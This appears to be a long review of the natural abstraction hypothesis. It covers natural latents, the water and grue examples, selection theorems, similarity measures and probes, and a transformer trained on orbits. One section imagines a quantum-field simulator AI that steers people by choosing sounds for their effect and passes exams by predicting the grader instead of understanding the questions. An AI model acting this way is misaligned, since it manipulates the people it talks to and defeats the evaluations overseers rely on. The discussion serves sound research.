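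Some results partly address this problem. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a weighted average of several models' predictions. If a latent stays natural whatever the weights, it is approximately natural for each model separately. The discussion of *Natural Latents* reports that another version of the theory, for Solomonoff inductors, does tolerate approximate agreement. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) imagines two of them as a customer and a bartender, who agree on which drinks count as "one of those" after pointing at a single glass. No real computer can run a Solomonoff inductor, so this result doesn't carry over directly to trained AI systems.

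The discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O is a good test of the theorem because it changed people's predictions, yet the concept of water seems to have survived. Nobody in 1750 would have predicted that an electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen for each volume of oxygen. If *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> included that experiment, people in 1750 and modern chemists would make different predictions, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

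Suppose instead that *X*<sub>1</sub> is the temperature at which a sample of liquid freezes and *X*<sub>2</sub> the temperature at which it boils. The two sides would largely agree about these temperatures. Among familiar liquids, either temperature is enough to tell whether the sample is water, so the old concept, water, is redundant. The new concept is the chemist's description of the sample, including any dissolved salt. It mediates because it explains the connection between the freezing and boiling temperatures. The old concept must then be approximately a function of the new one, provided the remaining disagreement is harmless. The new concept can be finer, and distinguish ordinary water from heavy water, for example, because we only need to translate from the new concept to the old.

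This explains how "water" could survive, but only by choosing observations that the old theory turned out to predict correctly. In 1750 nobody knew which predictions those would be. Likewise, an AI's designers don't know which of their own theories' predictions the AI's discoveries will confirm.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a translation preserves everything some people mean by "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. If it freezes and boils like water, the concept defined by *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> includes it. Putnam argued that it isn't water, because the word refers to whatever the familiar liquid consists of, even before anyone knows what that is. If he is right, a perfect translation of how people in 1750 recognised water could still include liquids that their word didn't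 refer to.

The agents must also divide their observations into the same variables, because the choice of variables affects what is redundant, as it did with the two particles on a line. In *A visual guide to natural latents*, someone measures the height and colour of flowers in a mixture of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Species is a natural latent for the height and colour of a single plant, because either measurement reveals the species and the species explains why the two are correlated. It is not a natural latent for two randomly chosen plants. Even when the agents use the same variables, the latent depends on the data. If someone painted all the tulips blue, anyone who identified them by colour would need a new rule.

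### Deterministic latents and layers of concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs below some threshold temperature, and you get goose pimples below the same threshold. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin, but you still don't know what the temperature is. The temperature is therefore a "stochastic" natural latent. Whether it is below the threshold is a "deterministic" one, because you can tell from either the mirror or your skin.

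Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the translation guarantee for them is weaker. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it. The flaw doesn't affect the translation theorem, because that theorem assumes deterministic redundancy.

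A year later, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux* (2026), produced with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. That factor is too large for the result to have much practical use, since a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below 1.8 bits. Other researchers soon reduced the factor to 96, which lowers the guarantee to about 0.1 bits, and one reported that the factor can't go below about 1.95. Lorell declined to write out his proof in prose because it is so convoluted, and for now it offers little insight into why the result is true.

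A natural latent is a single variable, but people's concepts come in layers, such as "poodle", "dog" and "animal". Another extension, Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, handles these layers by allowing a separate latent for each subset of the observations. In an example from *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good model has a variable for the centre of each cluster and each group. In the ideal case, you could work out all the variables that apply to a point from that point alone.

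Two agents with ideal models of this kind can translate each concept if they take it together with the broader concepts above it. "Poodle", "dog" and "animal" would translate together, though "poodle" by itself might not. The agreement between natural latents is the special case with only one layer. The theory has few worked applications so far, and *Research directions in condensation* calls for better developed examples.

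### Do everyday concepts meet the conditions?

*Natural Latents* calculates errors only for its coin example. It argues informally for the temperature of a gas and the bias of a die. Its closest example to an everyday concept is the colour of a bicycle, which you can work out from any small patch of a photograph that shows part of the frame. The patches still have to be chosen carefully, because some show only tyre.

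A human concept is guaranteed a counterpart in an AI's latents only if it can be recovered from each of two separate observations. The intention of the woman waiting at the kerb can be recovered fairly well this way, but no two observations of the street would each reveal her views on inheritance tax. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of Victorian standards of politeness, which an outsider wouldn't quickly grasp from a few cases. A commenter on *Natural Latents* saw this as the main remaining difficulty, because people often care about things that are far from determined by ordinary sensor data.

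The theorem also doesn't imply that the AI has anything we would recognise as a concept. In the coin example, an AI that just stored the first 100 flips would satisfy it, because that list mediates between the batches and anyone can work out the bias from it. The AI's memory would contain the bias only in the sense that the data already did. One of the paper's authors told a reader that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused". The paper offers an intuition, but no proof, that predictors with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that suffice.

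## Must a capable predictor use redundantly encoded information as its concepts?

An AI that merely stored its data would satisfy the translation theorem, but premise 2 makes the stronger claim that capable learners represent redundantly encoded information in usable form. The usual argument for this starts from the fact that a brain or computer is a tiny part of the world it has to predict, so it must discard nearly all the information about that world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* estimates that an atomically precise description of an apple would need about 10<sup>25</sup> separate quantities, or degrees of freedom. To catch the apple as it rolls off a table, you need perhaps a dozen numbers for its position, velocity, orientation and spin.

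A predictor must discard some information, and which information it should keep depends largely on noise and distance. Storing details that they would wash out uses memory for no benefit. That is why the fleeing mouse can ignore the cat's hairs, as can a dog that wants to chase the cat and a vet who wants to weigh it. Wentworth added in *Alignment By Default* that summaries also save computation, because a system can use them to predict distant events without tracking every molecule at each step.

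The argument assumes that these creatures care about events on a similar scale. To a flea on the cat, the nearest hair matters more than where the cat is heading. So the argument supports expecting shared summaries only among minds that care about events on a similar scale, whatever else they want. An AI that helps people with everyday tasks would mostly meet this condition, but an AI that designs proteins might not.

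It is also unclear which minds the premise covers. *Natural Abstractions* reports Wentworth's guess that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Evolution and neural network training both apply such pressures, since they improve a system through many small changes. A simulation that a programmer wrote from the laws of physics would have a different origin and might not need summaries.

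### A simulator with no concept of a person

In the discussion of his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) imagined an AI that models the whole world directly in quantum field theory, the most fundamental description of matter that physicists have tested. Like the simulator that tracks every molecule, this AI would perfectly predict the woman at the kerb, including what she would say if asked why she was waiting, without using the concept of a woman, a bus or a wish.

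A reader objected that this AI could talk to people about their concepts, and would have to think in those concepts to do it. Wentworth replied that it could instead calculate what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker might make, and play the sound that led to the outcome it wanted. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers the grader would mark as correct, without working through what the questions mean. Fluent conversation therefore doesn't prove that a system uses human concepts. Stating a goal in this AI's own terms would require specifying it at the level of quantum fields.

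Wentworth was playing devil's advocate. He doesn't expect anyone to build such a system, and he put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at about 10–20%. But if even perfect prediction of people doesn't require a concept of a person, premise 2 has to depend on the limits of real systems.

Those limits are severe even if each particle has only two possible states. An ordinary computer may have to store 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers to describe *n* such particles exactly. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could avoid this growth, but it would still need an astronomical number of components to simulate a street.

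The simulator would also need the positions of the molecules, which no camera records. An AI with an ordinary camera couldn't work out the real arrangement, however much computing power it had. It would have to simulate a huge number of arrangements that fit the picture, then average the results.

### How much computing power would make human concepts unnecessary?

An AI could drop some human concepts long before it could simulate quantum fields. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one reader argued that a system will move towards the most predictive concepts available, and that quantum fields are only the extreme case. Another reader suggested that a system might use human-like approximations early in training because they take little compute, then lose them as it grows.

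Something like this has happened in weather forecasting. Forecasters once relied heavily on tracking fronts, the boundaries between warm and cold air. Physics-based computer models instead calculate pressure, temperature, wind and humidity in each cell of a grid. They have no variable for a front. More computing power made the concept unnecessary for the prediction, though forecasters can still work out the fronts from the grid and draw them on the map afterwards. The models also don't simulate individual molecules. They use temperature and pressure, which are compact summaries that people use too. An AI that no longer needs a concept may likewise replace it with a finer one that still determines the old one, as a chemist's description of a liquid determines whether it is water.

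For the woman at the kerb, the finer description might be of her neurons. An AI that could simulate all of her roughly 86 billion neurons would not need the concept "intention", and this would take far less computing power than simulating quantum fields. But the AI would also need to know what her neurons were doing, and a camera reveals almost nothing about that. A camera does show her gaze and stance, and "intention" is a good summary of what these reveal about her next move. The concept should therefore remain useful to an AI that only watches people from outside, even if it has plenty of computing power. This is less certain for an AI with detailed recordings of their brains.

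None of these writers gives a threshold, and it probably differs for each concept. Wentworth's argument in *Alignment By Default* was explicitly about the foreseeable future, because he thought real systems wouldn't have the capacity to use low-level models "any time soon". Premise 2 is therefore less secure for far more powerful systems, which worry Yudkowsky most.

If many different sets of concepts predict about equally well, an AI could match human performance without ever using human concepts. It would have to pass through them on its way to better ones if all concepts lay on a single line from worse to better.

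### Information that nobody can extract

Limited computing power makes premise 2 plausible, but it also creates a problem for the theory. Suppose a thousand transmitters broadcast the same encrypted message, which is either "yes" or "no". With standard public-key encryption, the broadcast and the published key together determine the message, so someone with unlimited computing power could work it out from any one transmitter. The message is redundantly encoded by the definitions based on mutual information. But if the encryption is secure, no feasible program can guess the message noticeably better than a coin toss, so premise 2 is false for this message, however capable the learner.

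The one-way permutation in *Natural Abstractions* makes the same point. The theory needs a measure of the information that a limited mind can use, and Chan and colleagues mention that such measures exist. One of them works as follows:

1. Let *V* be the set of prediction programs that the mind can afford to run.
2. Find the program in *V* that best predicts *Y* without seeing *X*. Measure its average surprise, where the surprise is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Call this *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*).
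3. Do the same for programs that can see *X*, and call the result *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*).
4. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is the difference, *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*).

If *V* contains every possible program, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information, which is 1 bit for the broadcast if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If *V* contains only feasible programs, the usable information is almost zero. A mind that has the private key can use the whole bit, so usable information depends on the mind as well as the world.

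Adopting this measure would mean redoing some of the proofs. The Telephone Theorem depends on mutual information never rising along the line of people, but usable information can rise. If the fifth person has the private key and whispers the decrypted message, the sixth can use information that the fourth could not. Chan and colleagues think the existing results might mostly carry over, but might also need important changes.

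The objection is weaker for concepts that an AI uses. To predict anything from an encrypted variable, the AI must be able to decrypt it, and anyone who can run the AI can make it decrypt the variable. People could then interpret the AI's predictions instead of its latents, as Alice did with Bob's model of the gas. This method reveals only facts that affect predictions people can read, and it doesn't show where the AI stores the concept.

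### Speed, temperature and "grue"

Even if a mind can use all the information about a gear's speed and temperature, it doesn't have to store them as two separate quantities. In suitable units, it could store their sum and difference:

*u* = speed + temperature

*v* = speed − temperature

You can calculate speed and temperature from *u* and *v*, and vice versa, so the two pairs predict everything equally well. Other weights give endless other pairs that work just as well. A mind that stored only *u* would do worse, because it couldn't tell a fast, cold gear from a slow, hot one. A mind therefore predicts worse if it loses either quantity, but no better if it stores speed and temperature instead of *u* and *v*.

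A predictor might save work by storing the gear's speed and temperature separately rather than as *u* and *v*, each of which combines the two. The motion of the belt that the gear drives depends on the gear's speed, and whether the gear burns your finger depends mostly on its temperature, so the predictor can often check one number instead of two. It can often update just one as well. If someone puts a flame under the gear, the temperature changes while the speed stays about the same, but *u* and *v* both change. For a neural network, though, this advantage may be small, because networks combine their variables at every layer anyway and recovering the speed from *u* and *v* takes very little extra computation.

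As Chan and colleagues describe it, the claim that most minds use a roughly discrete set of concepts can hold even if different minds have slightly different versions of a concept, as long as neighbouring concepts don't blend together. When they wrote, the mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information at once and gave no way to divide it into separate concepts.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a deeper version of this problem in the 1950s. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so no observation yet favours "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue". But emeralds first examined after 2050 will be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is.

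"Grue" looks needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on which words you start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if someone examines the object before 2050, and green otherwise. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raised the similar problem that things clustered under one description may be scattered under another. For example, two nearly identical greys, one very slightly red and the other very slightly green, are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue, but a third of the colour wheel apart when described by hue.

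Another reader replied that the theory relies on information, which doesn't depend on distances of this kind. The reader gave the example of a scatter of dots from two groups, smoothly distorted until the groups no longer look like clusters. The shortest description of the dots still includes two groups, and you can still guess fairly well which group each dot came from.

This answers the problem with the greys but not the problem with "grue". To calculate mutual information, you need a probability distribution, and people who generalise with "green" and "grue" disagree about the distribution. They would have to agree on the likely colour of future emeralds before they could use information theory to choose between the two concepts.

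Something besides the data must favour "green" over "grue", and for physical properties it could be the sensors. Eyes and cameras respond to the wavelength of light, whatever the date. A mind with either can sort emeralds into green and blue by looking, but would also need to know the date to pick out the grue ones. A mind with limited resources therefore has a reason to prefer "green". This reason gives much less support to concepts like "betrayal", which don't correspond to anything that a sensor detects directly.

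### Nature or shared pressures?

The central idea of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is that minds may form the same concepts partly because of what the minds themselves have in common. The post accepts that every physical mind has limited computing power and benefits from compressing its data, but learners may also share sensors, training data and a sense of scale. Human world models centre on roughly a metre, a second and a kilogram, and a creature that relied on smell would form different concepts from one that relied on sight. Convergence can also depend on earlier accidents. Sharks could only evolve their shape because they had a spine, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with very different bodies.

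The post's main example is an experiment on image classifiers. These networks usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but adding a faint pattern that looks like noise to a person can make a network confidently label a picture of an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. The resulting networks were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change from cloud to mountain added a dark outline and turned the white of the cloud into snow. The post concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on a network's architecture as well as its data.

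This result also fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. A real object remains the same object when it moves away and looks smaller. People see this constantly, but separate photographs hardly show it. Fort and colleagues required the network to give consistent answers at different resolutions, which gave it a fact about the world that its data had mostly left out. It isn't surprising that its concepts then became more like ours.

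Several readers doubted that the two hypotheses differ. One wrote that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are two sides of the same phenomenon. Another thought the answer depended on how universal the shared pressures are. If minds converge because they all need to predict well and save time and memory, the two hypotheses are nearly the same. If they must also have similar bodies, operate at a similar scale or learn from the same text, the natural abstraction hypothesis is much weaker.

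The second reader's test is good because it leads to different predictions. If the extra pressures matter, an AI with unfamiliar sensors and no human-made data would form noticeably different concepts from ours, even in the same world. Comparing separately trained networks can test this only if the networks differ in the relevant ways. The post counts natural latents as one source of convergence, since in those cases the world supplies a stable summary, but denies that they explain all of it.

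### Does any theorem show that training selects for these concepts?

A selection theorem shows that systems under a certain pressure, such as training or natural selection, will develop a particular property. In March 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that no selection theorem yet implied that minds would learn similar concepts. Some later results come closer to implying this.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments. Treatment A can work only if the patient has a certain hidden condition, and treatment B only if the patient doesn't. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition, tells the agent that probability, and watches which treatment it chooses. If the agent switches from B to A when the probability reaches 25%, it is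 behaving as if A were three times as likely to cure the patients it can help as B is to cure the patients B can help. With enough such experiments, you can reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The theorem shows that if the agent chooses nearly optimally in all of them, the reconstructed model must be approximately correct. A companion result by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that can pursue long chains of goals. The error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of goals in a chain.

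Levine points out that the first theorem doesn't show how the agent represents this model, or whether it represents it at all. The quantum-field simulator would choose treatments perfectly, so it would satisfy the theorem without having any concept of a patient. In the treatment example, the experimenter supplies the concepts in the reconstructed model by choosing to describe the situation in terms of conditions and cures.

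*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent that bets on whether a particular outcome will follow a particular series of actions. It proves that the agent can do well on average only if its memory distinguishes most of the histories that call for opposite, confident bets. For example, suppose an AI watches the woman at the kerb on two occasions and the current camera image is the same both times. The earlier images make it 90% likely that she will step forward on the first occasion, but only 10% likely on the second. If the AI's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way, and it will be right only half the time on average. An AI that remembered the difference would be right 90% of the time. Unlike the theorems about reconstructing a model from choices, this one allows for agents that see only part of the world.

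Nayebi also proves a form of convergence. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers any distinctions that the bets don't require, then the state of either agent's memory determines the state of the other's.

This is the closest of these results to premise 2, but it depends on strong assumptions. Nayebi doesn't show that training removes the unnecessary distinctions. The simulator tracks every particle, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. We would need the argument from limited computing power to explain why real systems are different. The result also depends on which bets the agents face. If no bet depends on whether the woman keeps her promises, neither agent needs anything like the concept of a promise.

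Two memories can also match in this sense without being easy to translate into each other. One agent might store speed and temperature while the other stores their sum and difference. One memory could be a one-way permutation of the other, making translation practically impossible in one direction. So these theorems show that an agent must keep the distinctions its tasks depend on, but not that it will keep them in a form people would recognise.

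## What would count as evidence for or against the claim?

Suppose two AI systems watch the same street, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, and only the first forms the concept "blue". Few supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis would count this against it, because they could blame the camera. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that supporters can excuse any failure to share concepts in a similar way, by pointing to a difference in one of four things:

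- Sensors, as with the two cameras.
- Environment. Someone from North Sentinel Island has no concept of a laptop because they have never come across one.
- Constraints. A tarantula wouldn't acquire the concept "Bulgaria" from lectures on Bulgarian history.
- Goals. Two systems play a game on a six-by-six grid, flipping squares between black and white. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the other for a white rim and a black centre. If memory is limited, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre".

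If supporters allow all four excuses, they are left claiming that nearly identical systems form the same concepts, which is close to trivial.

In his reply, Wentworth fully accepted only the excuse about environment. He denied that systems need similar sensors, though he expects that the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they developed concepts of both as their capabilities grew. He also rejected the excuses about constraints and goals, and said that a lack of convergence when these differ would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. This applies only if the system's constraints and goals reward general-purpose abilities and the system acquires them, he added. A narrower system might use only some of the natural concepts.

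The grid game doesn't meet this condition, because each system has a single narrow task. It is also a poor test if the squares start with independent random colours, because then no square carries information about any other, and premise 1 gives no reason to expect shared concepts. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. One commenter pointed out that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

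Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis testable but leaves a loophole. If someone finds a system that lacks a human concept, a supporter can always say that it isn't capable enough yet. To close the loophole, researchers have to measure capability separately. A failure to share a concept should count against the hypothesis if:

1. both systems can get the relevant information from their environment, whatever their sensors;
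2. both do well on a wide range of tasks, which researchers chose without reference to the concept;
3. neither uses vastly more data or computing power than the other, since Wentworth accepts that a system could do without natural concepts at enormous cost;
4. researchers established beforehand that the concept summarises redundantly encoded information;
5. the same test does find the concept in a system known to have it.

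Differences between human cultures can be evidence against the claim. In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Sotala described how traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage between two islands by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, though it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators and the anthropologists had the same kind of brain and could observe the same ocean, so this is good evidence against a single best set of concepts for navigation. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's version, in which minds use different concepts from a discrete set and can learn the ones they lack.

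### A test for each premise

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposed an experiment for each of his three sub-claims. For premises 1 and 3, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and calculate what information reaches its distant parts. They would then check whether a small summary holds that information and whether people recognise the summary. For premise 2, they would train AI systems in a simulated environment whose natural concepts they already knew, and look for those concepts inside the systems. Premise 4 and the claim that concepts form a roughly discrete set need separate tests.

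| Claim | A result that would support it | A result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: the world encodes some information redundantly, but not most | In most simulated systems, a few numbers hold nearly all the information that distant parts share | Each extra number adds about as much information as the last, so no small summary is adequate |
| Premise 2: capable learners represent that information in usable form | Capable systems with different designs and goals all represent and use a summary that researchers calculated in advance | An equally capable system predicts just as well, at similar cost, without representing the summary |
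| Premise 3: human concepts summarise that information | The calculated summaries match concepts people already have | People recognise few of the summaries, or their own concepts cut across them |
| Premise 4: the world encodes facts about people in the same way | Several separate records of someone's behaviour each reveal the same fact about what she wants | No single record reveals much, or different records point to different answers |
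| Discreteness: concepts don't blend into each other | Separately trained systems represent a gear's speed and temperature, but not mixtures of them | Each system settles on a different mixture |

The result for premise 1 will usually be a matter of degree. For gas in a box, a few numbers predict most of what matters, and details such as air currents add little. Plants are less clear-cut, since a commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* recalled that two numbers capture about 80% of the variation in eight characteristics of plant species, such as height and seed size, but saw no obvious reason to stop at two. If most systems were like the plants, that would be evidence against premise 1.

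A result can also support premise 1 without testing premise 3. In one early simulation, a summary of roughly 3 to 10 numbers was enough to capture the relationship between two distant regions with 110 variables each. But the variables belonged to a randomly connected network, and people have no concepts for the parts of such a network.

### Measuring similarity

Wentworth said the hypothesis is about the structures inside different systems, so it would not be enough for them to make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. One way to compare these structures is to show two networks the same inputs and check whether both arrange the inputs similarly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) sets out the main scores for doing this.

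Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement. Record the activity of one layer in each network and subtract each neuron's average. Put the results in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The simplest version of CKA is then

CKA(*X*,*Y*) = ‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖<sup>2</sup> / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and is high when inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other.

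Neighbour overlap ignores exact distances. For each input, find the *k* inputs that produce the most similar activity in each network, and work out what fraction of these neighbours the networks share. The score is the average over all inputs. In this example, *k* is 2 and each network has a single neuron:

| Picture | Activity in A | Nearest two in A | Activity in B | Nearest two in B | Shared |
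|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, horse | 4 | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | 1 | cat, horse | 0 | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Horse | 3 | dog, cat | 30 | lorry, car | 0 of 2 |
| Car | 10 | lorry, horse | 40 | lorry, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Lorry | 12 | car, horse | 33 | horse, car | 2 of 2 |

The overlap is 0.8. The networks differ only on the horse, which is closest to the animals in A and to the vehicles in B.

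Neither score can test discreteness. Suppose one network stores a gear's speed and temperature, and another stores their sum and difference. On a graph, switching from one pair to the other flips and rotates the points and enlarges the distances between them by a factor of √2. Every gear therefore keeps the same neighbours, and both scores are a perfect 1. To tell these networks apart, researchers would have to examine individual neurons.

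### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activity. To probe for a gear's speed, they could record the activity while the network processes many videos of gears, find the weighted sum of neuron activity that best matches the true speeds, and test it on new videos. If the sum also matches the speeds in those videos, the network's activity contains the information in a simple form.

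Success with a more powerful probe is weaker evidence that a network has a concept, because the probe may compute the concept itself. For example, a probe could calculate the temperature of a gas from a simulation of every molecule, even though the simulation doesn't represent temperature. A simple probe can fail because of how the network was set up, rather than because of anything in the environment. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports an experiment with small networks that learned about the shape and colour of objects. By the paper's measure, their representations were less abstract when the initial random weights were larger, and more abstract when the networks had more layers. Researchers should vary the size of the initial weights and the number of layers before treating a failed probe as evidence against premise 2.

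Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. For that, researchers have to intervene:

1. Show the network a slow gear and record the activity that seems to represent its speed.
2. Show it a fast gear, but replace the corresponding activity with the recording.
3. Check whether the network now predicts that the belt will move slowly.

If the prediction doesn't change, the network probably wasn't using what the probe found.

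Interventions can also test how a network reaches an answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". For two circles and two stars, the answer is yes. If the network judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, replacing its judgement of the circles with its judgement of a circle and a square should change its answer to no. Researchers couldn't find these separate judgements by sorting the neurons into groups, but did find them after translating the activity into combinations of neurons. Translating is reasonable because networks tend to spread information over many overlapping neurons, but an elaborate translation has the same weakness as a powerful probe.

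These methods also find only the concepts that researchers look for. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies the interpretable model that such interventions test. A network could pass every test for human concepts and also have many other concepts that nobody thought to test for. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* had a similar worry about theories that start from "dogs are things" and work backwards. They preferred the example of thermodynamics, which started from the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy. Calculating the redundant information before looking inside a network would reduce this problem.

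### Three controls

Some agreement happens by chance. To measure how much, researchers can shuffle the data, for example by pairing A's activity for the cat with B's activity for the lorry. With *n* inputs, the average neighbour overlap after shuffling is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for the five pictures. Of the 120 possible pairings, 16 score 0.8 or more, so the networks' score is weak evidence that they agree. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, the chance level is below 1%.

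For CKA, the chance level rises with the number of neurons. If two layers of 1,024 neurons produced only independent random noise, their CKA on 1,024 inputs would be about 0.5. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the data 200 times and finding the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. They set that score as the new zero and rescale so that a perfect match is still 1. Researchers often report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each, for example, have 144 pairs of layers. To correct for this, researchers must also pick the best match after every shuffle. The correction removed most of an apparent trend in CKA but left the one in neighbour overlap.

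It also helps to know how high a score could realistically be, because even networks that differ only in their random starting point don't match perfectly. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) uses the variation among such networks as its yardstick when comparing networks trained on natural inputs with those trained on symbolic ones.

Untrained networks are a second control. Two networks with random weights will usually agree more than shuffled data, because each responds similarly to nearly identical photographs. A probe may also find a concept in a random network if the concept is easy to extract from the input. Agreement between trained networks is evidence that they learned something in common only if it exceeds the agreement between untrained ones.

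The third control is to train systems without human-made data. A network trained to predict the English captions of photographs will do better if it represents the photographs in terms of English concepts, as a commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* noted. It would then share those concepts with people even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. Removing the captions isn't enough, because people also chose what to photograph. Simulations and recordings from unattended sensors are better, as are games that a system learns by playing against itself, though people invented most of the games. A camera above a street will still record buses, which is fine because buses are part of the environment. Many parts of the scene carry information about them, so premise 2 predicts that a capable system will learn to represent them.

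### Learning from a few examples

Wentworth also uses an informal test that doesn't require looking inside a network. He asks whether people can usually work out what he means from a few examples, without a definition. The test assumes that natural concepts are discrete. If they don't come arbitrarily close to one another, a rough indication is enough to pick one out.

Suppose a child has a list of a million possible concepts, each of which applies to about one thing in a thousand. If the concepts are unrelated, seeing one apple rules out all but about a thousand of them. A second apple leaves about one wrong concept alongside the right one, and a third will nearly always rule that one out. If the list also contained many slight variations on "apple", three examples couldn't distinguish between them.

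Passing the test is evidence that people already had something close to the concept, or could form it easily. It doesn't show why, and similar brains could be the reason. It also doesn't show that the concept describes anything real. Most people feel they understand "a perfectly fair voting system", but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A few examples also leave borderline cases open. Two people who learned "tree" from the same three oaks might disagree about a plastic Christmas tree.

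Failing the test shows even less, because a natural concept can be too complicated for people to learn this way. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence typical of trees. A huge number of trees carry it, but it is too long for anyone to hold in mind.

The test is more informative for AI systems, because a shared brain design couldn't explain a match with human concepts. Researchers could train a network without labels or other human-made data, then count how many labelled pictures it needs to learn "apple". If it needed three and an untrained network of the same design needed thousands, the first network's training must have given it something close to the human concept.

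## Do learning systems recover the concepts of physics?

Physics should be the easiest place to find shared concepts, because its quantities have exact definitions and leave traces in many places, and researchers can simulate as much data as they like. If networks that predict physical systems well still lack physicists' concepts, premise 2 looks doubtful for harder concepts like "promise".

A network might represent the variables physicists use, such as distance and force, or an equivalent set from which they can be easily calculated. It might also rely on shortcuts that predict well in training but fail elsewhere. Iten and colleagues (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2022) used neural networks to look for physical variables in data. Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but they had built his laws of motion into their network, so their result did not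 show what a general-purpose network would find by itself.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that assumes the planets stay put.

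Newton explained such orbits by a force between the sun and each planet, *F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had anything like this concept, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. A network that already represented distance and direction should have been able to learn the task from so few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. A simple program given the true positions, velocities and masses did well by copying from the two most similar examples.

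They then fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems and had another program search for a formula that matched the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law all five times from the simple program's answers.

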